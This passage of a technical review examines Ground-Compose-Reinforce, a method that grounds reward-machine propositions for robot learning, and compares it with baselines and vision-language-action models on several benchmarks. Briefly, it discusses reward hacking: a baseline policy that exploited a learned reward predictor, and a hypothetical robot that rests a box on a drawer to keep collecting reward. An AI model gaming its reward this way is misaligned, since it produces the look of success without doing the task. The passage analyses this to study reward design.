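4. Retrain the classifier on the old and new labels, and then retrain the policy, which would otherwise keep heading for the misread states. Repeat the first check on new episodes, since the agent may now find a different error. The classifier also needs a test on separate, older labelled trajectories, because correcting one mistake can introduce another. Passing both tests still doesn't show that the classifier will work for a task that leads the agent elsewhere.

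In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, Li and colleagues made the first comparison throughout training, using simulator code for the true labels. The comparison exposed reward hacking in a baseline that predicted task rewards directly. On a physical robot, someone would have to watch the recordings to get the true labels.

At 20 steps per episode, 100 GeoGrid episodes contain 2,000 states, compared with 500,000 in the grounding dataset. The new task's reward now requires extra labels, but later tasks can use the improved propositions.

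### What a formal task leaves ambiguous

The second check is possible because a reward machine, unlike a network that maps a whole episode to a number, shows which transition and propositions produced each reward. For example, a designer can see that the agent earned a reward of 1 because "blue" and "triangle" triggered the move from u₂ to u₃.

A reward machine is unambiguous over its vocabulary, but it does not define what its propositions mean. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this ambiguity remains a concern in Ground-Compose-Reinforce. Suppose the labels mark the red box as "lifted" whenever it is above a certain height. A robot could then place the box on top of a drawer, let go, and continue to earn the reward for holding it. The classifier's outputs would match every label, and the perceived and true returns would be equal.

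*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that improving the reward model can in principle stop agents from exploiting a misspecified reward. To fix a misread circle, the designer has to add correct labels. For the box on the drawer, the designer has to decide whether "lifted" requires the gripper to hold the box, then relabel the examples that the old definition got wrong.

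## Which new tasks and situations the method reaches

If the learned labelling function is correct, it gives the correct reward for any task expressed in its propositions. But the agent still has to learn each new task, and the labels may be wrong in situations missing from the stored trajectories. How far the method extends therefore depends on whether the task, the situation or both are new.

| What is new | Example | Status in Ground-Compose-Reinforce |
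|---|---|---|
| Formula | "Green, then red" instead of "red, then green" | Correct reward follows from the construction if the labels are right |
| Behaviour | Lifting three boxes in turn when each recording handles one | Shown in simulation |
| States | Known objects in new positions | Shown in simulation |
| States | A fourth box or a larger grid | Untested, and the networks' inputs have no room for it |
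| Propositions | "The box is on top of the drawer" | Impossible without new labels |
| Dynamics | A floor that slows the agent down | Untested |

### Five kinds of novelty

A new formula is the easiest case because correct labels guarantee correct rewards, but the agent may still fail to learn a good policy. In GeoGrid's Logic task, the agent trained without shaping received almost perfectly accurate rewards and still scored 0.00 after 15 million steps.

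An experiment is needed to show whether the method can produce new behaviour. Li and colleagues chose DrawerWorld tasks that combine movements found separately in the recordings, such as lifting the red box and lifting the blue one. They did not test a task that needs a movement missing from every recording.

The classifier labels GeoGrid layouts with near-perfect accuracy even though almost all of them are new to it, but these layouts only change the positions of the same six objects. The network's layers fit an 8 by 8 grid and could not process a 10 by 10 one. Each cell's six numbers presumably stand for three colours, two shapes and the agent, so they could not represent a yellow object. A fourth box in DrawerWorld would similarly need extra inputs.

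New propositions require new labels and retraining for the classifier and any value functions used in shaping. GenZ-LTL accepted new colours without retraining, but only because its robot sensed them the same way as the old ones. Li and colleagues suggest representing propositions as text in future work. A classifier could then take a proposition's name as input, and might recognize some propositions it had not been trained on.

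When an environment's dynamics change, the same action has a different effect. *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces BabyAI++, a gridworld for studying this. Its coloured floor tiles have different effects: a trap ends the episode, a sticky tile takes three actions to leave, and another tile swaps forward and backward. The pairing of colours with effects changes between episodes, and the agent receives a text describing it. During training, the agents saw every colour and every effect but not every pairing. Existing language-guided methods performed much worse when the tests included the missing pairings.

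Ground-Compose-Reinforce would probably handle part of such a change. Its labels depend on the state and not on how the agent got there, so a red object on a sticky tile is still red. The policy also trains after the task arrives, so it could learn the new effects if they stayed the same between episodes. The primitive value functions would be less reliable, because they come from trajectories recorded under the old dynamics. If a sticky tile lay between the agent and the red triangle, they would underestimate the number of steps needed to reach it. Li and colleagues' shaping formula does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, so such errors could affect the final behaviour as well as the speed of learning.

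### Seven tasks compared with the stored trajectories

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times for each of seven tasks. They trained the policies for between 2.5 million steps (Sequence, the three-triangle task) and 20 million (Show-Green-Box). They then tested each policy on 100 episodes in GeoGrid or 20 in DrawerWorld, computing rewards from the true labels. The table compares the results with the returns that the stored trajectories would have had on the same tasks.

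| Task | Average in the data | Best in the data | Trained agent (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: Sequence | 0.04 | 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| GeoGrid: Loop | 0.04 | 3 | 5.36 ± 0.08 |
| GeoGrid: Logic | 0.00 | 1 | 0.94 ± 0.01 |
| GeoGrid: Safety | −0.84 | 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrawerWorld: Hold-Red-Box | 41.7 | 736 | 1538 ± 130 |
| DrawerWorld: Pickup-Each-Box | 0 | 0 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrawerWorld: Show-Green-Box | 0.22 | 1 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |

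Pickup-Each-Box is the clearest case of new behaviour. No recording earns any reward on this task, yet the trained agent lifts the red, blue and green boxes in order in practically all of the 100 test episodes over the five runs.

In Loop, the best of 5,000 random trajectories completes three rounds of the triangles, and the trained agent averages 5.36 rounds. The paper also lists 5.36 as the maximum, but only because it was the highest average in any of the experiments. It still seems close to the real limit. If the test episodes last 100 steps like the stored ones, the agent reaches a triangle about every six steps, and two random cells are on average a little over five steps apart.

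The comparison for Hold-Red-Box is less informative because the person who steered the arm was recording generic movements and had no reason to hold the box as long as possible. The agent more than doubles the best return in the data, but it has learned to continue a behaviour the data already contain. Its results also vary considerably, since a standard error of 130 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 290.

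For Sequence, Logic and Safety, at least one random trajectory already succeeds, so the agent is doing reliably what a random walker does rarely or, for Logic, almost never.

Show-Green-Box, where the robot may have to open a drawer before it can lift the green box, is the exception. About 77 of the 350 recordings would succeed at this task, far more than at Pickup-Each-Box. Yet the agent reaches only 0.61, even with the longest training of the seven tasks. Li and colleagues do not explain why. The correct behaviour depends on where the box starts, so the agent may have learned some starting positions better than others, but false labels could also be responsible.

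### Why the three baselines failed

Li and colleagues compared their method with three that do not build a task's reward from separate propositions. All three scored 0 on every DrawerWorld task. Their GeoGrid scores were hardly better:

| Task | Stored trajectories, average | Cloning with a formula | Cloning for known tasks | Predicting rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 |
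| Loop | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Logic | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | −0.84 | −0.84 | −0.85 | −0.14 |

The first baseline is the formula-conditioned imitation policy described earlier. Each of its training formulas followed one of five templates: visiting places, visiting them in sequence, visiting them in a strict order, patrolling, and avoiding something throughout. The Safety task combines visiting places in sequence with avoiding something throughout, so its formula would have been new to the policy even if the recordings had shown competent behaviour.

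The second baseline knew the seven tasks in advance and imitated only trajectories with a positive return. In GeoGrid, these trajectories offer little more to imitate than the others, because they are random walks that succeeded by luck. Pickup-Each-Box had no successful trajectories to imitate. The score of 0 on Show-Green-Box is more surprising, because about 77 of its recordings were successful. The policy probably failed there because small errors took it into states that the operator never recorded, where it had no example to follow.

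The third baseline also had access to the tasks in advance. For each environment, a single network took the history as input and predicted the reward, the end of the episode and the optimal value for every task. Li and colleagues computed its training targets by running each task's reward machine on the true labels. They then trained a policy with PPO on the predicted rewards, using the predicted values for reward shaping.

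In GeoGrid, the network predicted almost no reward on any task except Safety. Very few recorded steps complete a task, so a network that always predicts 0 is almost always right. Examples of single propositions such as "red" are much more common. Safety has frequent penalties, and the agent's score of −0.14 on it suggests that it learned to avoid most triangles but not to finish the task.

In DrawerWorld, the final policies had high perceived returns but near-zero true returns, because the agent had found behaviour that the network wrongly rewarded. In Pickup-Each-Box, every reward in the training data was 0, so any nonzero reward the network predicted for it was an error.

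Small errors can accumulate. If the network predicts a reward of 0.005 instead of 0 at each step, the perceived return after 1,000 steps is 5, although the task's maximum return is 1. A reward machine for Pickup-Each-Box can't accumulate errors this way, because it gives no reward until the final transition and then ends the episode. False labels can still trigger that transition, but the return can't exceed 1.

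### Weaknesses of the comparison

The two cloning baselines never interact with the environment before their test, while Ground-Compose-Reinforce trains on each task for millions of steps. This difference matters most in GeoGrid, where a method that just copied the random recordings would fail with or without composition. The GeoGrid results therefore show the value of this training as much as that of propositions. The score for cloning with a formula on Safety can't be interpreted because the printed formula contradicts itself.

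The reward predictor is the fairest comparison because its policy had the same opportunity to train. However, the two methods differ in more than how they learn rewards. The reward predictor's policy must track its progress with a recurrent network, whereas the policy in Ground-Compose-Reinforce receives the machine state as an input. The poor reward predictions are enough to explain the reward predictor's failure, but the experiment doesn't show how much the need to track progress contributed.

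The experiment also lacks a run with the true labelling function, which Pannacci and colleagues included as an upper bound. The learning curves partly make up for this by plotting perceived and true returns together. In GeoGrid the two are nearly identical, so the 0.94 on Logic probably reflects imperfect policy training, not bad labels. The missing run would be especially useful for Show-Green-Box. If an agent with true labels also reached about 0.61, the problem would lie in exploration or training, whereas a score of 1 would make the classifier the most likely cause.

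The hand-written code that labelled the stored data could also have computed the task rewards directly, so neither environment needed a learned labelling function. Withholding the code during practice reasonably imitates a setting where no such code exists, but the classifier still learned from labels that were probably cleaner than human annotators would provide.

The inputs are also unusually convenient because neither environment uses camera images. With a camera in DrawerWorld, the classifier and the value functions would first have to locate the box, which the gripper might hide.

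Li and colleagues built or adapted both environments and chose the propositions, data and tasks. This let them control exactly which combinations the recordings contained, which is hard to do with a large public dataset, but it also meant that no other group had published scores for these tasks. The experiment gives good evidence that labels for single states are a better use of a small dataset than rewards for whole tasks, but much weaker evidence that the method would beat a well-designed competitor, particularly one that had already learned from other data.

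### The case for learning composition from scale

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are such a competitor. They take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output robot movements. Most start from a vision-language model already trained on a large collection of images and text. Their designers expect the model to learn how words combine from enough varied examples, much as a language model does, so they do not list propositions or write automata.

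The argument is strong against a fixed vocabulary. A user may ask for "the object I would use to eat soup", and nobody designing a kitchen robot would have labelled that proposition in advance. A model that can interpret the phrase can act on it without labels, reward or practice for that request.

The company Physical Intelligence has published perhaps the strongest evidence for this view. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about five billion parameters that learned from many kinds of robot, successful and failed attempts, videos of people, and material on the web. Besides an instruction, each training example could include the next subtask, images of an intermediate goal, and a rating of how well the robot performed. These details helped the model learn from poor examples without imitating their mistakes.

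The model followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen, with much higher success than the company's earlier models. It also followed instructions that contradicted its training data. In all the recordings of one task, the robot put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, but the model could do the reverse on request. It also scooped rice into a cooker and wiped a pair of headphones, although no data had been collected for these tasks.

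It also transferred a skill to a different robot. The model folded shirts with a large two-armed robot in 80% of attempts, helped by generated images of intermediate goals, although the company had collected no laundry data on that robot. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with it, succeeded in 80.6% of 30 attempts. Ground-Compose-Reinforce has no comparable result for a new robot body, which changes the effects of actions.

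Ai and colleagues also tested where the generalization came from by training one version without the 20% of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first was much worse at short unseen tasks, although both had the same amount of data, so how varied the tasks are seems to matter more than how much data there is.

This agrees with a controlled study of image recognition, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025). In its basic settings, accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on combinations missing from training. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a wider range of concepts helped. These results suggest that scale can produce compositional generalization if it adds variety.

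The developers of π0.7 acknowledge that it is less reliable on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, where it succeeds between 60% and 80% of the time, than on familiar tasks, where success is often above 90%. It fails when asked directly to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which can take five minutes and several stages, so a person has to coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a second policy to give these instructions, and it roughly matched the human coach on five tasks. The second policy can replace the person in later attempts, but someone first has to coach each kind of task.

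There is also some doubt about how new the tasks are. Ai and colleagues say they have so much data that they cannot determine for certain which tasks the model has effectively seen. For example, similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), accordingly describes "the first signs of compositional generalization". Li and colleagues can make a much firmer claim about DrawerWorld, because they know that none of its 350 recordings shows all three boxes being lifted.

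### Tests on unseen combinations

Other researchers have tested VLAs by recombining familiar parts of a task. In an example from *Do What You Say* (2025), a robot has learned to put the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in a basket, and separately to put the orange juice there. The new task is to put in the orange juice and the tomato sauce, which would be trivial for someone who understands the instructions.

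In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. They changed the destination, the object to move or the scene of a training task, one at a time. A further condition used an object absent from training. Each condition had 200 trials per model. The table gives success rates.

| Model | Original tasks | New destination | Different target object | Unseen object | Different scene | Average of the changes |
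|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 39.0% | 9.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 13.5% | 1.5% | 34.5% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| π0 | 86.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

The models' high scores on the original tasks are therefore weak evidence that they use the instruction. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from other recent studies, in which models with high success rates also showed memorization and weak use of instructions.

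A second benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, is even harder. In one of its tests, the instruction names a different object in the same scene, so a robot that repeats a training movement fails. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and that π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of attempts in each of four groups of tasks. Zhang and colleagues found 25% success for a changed target, so the result depends heavily on the choice of tasks, but both figures are far below the scores on familiar instructions.

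Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. A recording contains hundreds of different images and actions but usually only one instruction. If a scene always comes with the same task, the model can predict the right movement from the image without using the instruction. To try to prevent this, they first trained the part of the model that produces movements, using no language, and then added the instructions. Their best version succeeded in 12% to 62% of attempts, depending on the group. This is a large improvement, but the robot still failed most of the time in three of the four groups.

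Explicit structure does not guarantee success either. Xu and colleagues also tested CaP-X, in which a language model writes a program that calls learned robot skills. It succeeded in 14% to 18% of attempts in the three groups they report results for. A program can specify the right object and order, but the robot still has to recognize the object and carry out each skill.

Zhang and colleagues offer a useful diagnosis of where the models fail. They divide the probability of success into two factors:

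P(success) = P(reaches the right object) × P(success, given that it does).

They consider the first factor the main problem, because the robot often goes to the object from training although it could handle the correct one if it got there. To test this, they added a program that identifies the object named in the instruction, gets its position from a separate vision module and guides the gripper to a suitable starting point. The original model then takes over, with no further training. This raised success on changed tasks by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 points on a real robot.

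These gains support one idea behind Ground-Compose-Reinforce, learning what words refer to separately from learning how to act. They also show that a designer can add this separation to a VLA without replacing the VLA. The guidance needs the objects' positions, which are easier to obtain accurately in a simulator than from a camera.

### Why 350 trajectories do not settle the matter

Li and colleagues trained their baselines from scratch on at most 350 robot recordings. None of the baselines started from a pretrained model or received instructions in ordinary language. Their scores of zero in DrawerWorld therefore do not show that large language-conditioned policies would fail there. Supporters of scale claim that composition appears only after training on much larger and more varied data, so they would expect these networks to fail.

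The poor LIBERO results aren't conclusive evidence against generalisation, because they come from models whose final training used a limited set of tasks, where objects and destinations often appear in fixed pairs. In another benchmark that Xu and colleagues used, where layouts, viewpoints and instructions varied at random, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts with familiar objects and 50% with an unseen object in an unseen environment. Neither LIBERO comparison includes the newer π0.7. Physical Intelligence announced access to its latest models through a beta programme in October 2026, which may make independent tests easier.

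The better approach also depends on whether we compare the number of recordings or the time from request to action. Ground-Compose-Reinforce needs few recordings, but every state needs a label, and every new task in DrawerWorld took at least 15 million steps of practice. At ten steps per second, that would take more than two weeks on a physical robot. π0.7 needs an enormous collection of data beforehand, but can then attempt a short new task at once.

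A fair test would use one robot with cameras and hold out the same combinations for both methods. The VLA would start from its usual pretraining and learn from the 350 recordings, with instructions written from their labels. Both policies would then get the same amount of practice, using rewards from the same learned labelling function. Another run with true labels would separate errors in recognizing propositions from errors in learning to act.

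That design also suggests a way to combine the approaches. The VLA would begin with useful movements, so it might lift a box without the long exploration that an untrained arm needs. The reward machine would track which box comes next and signal when the robot had succeeded. Li and colleagues propose extending their ideas to VLAs, and Ai and colleagues suggest autonomous reinforcement learning on new tasks as a next step for π0.7. The combined system would still need labelled examples for its rewards, even if the policy could follow instructions that use words outside the list.
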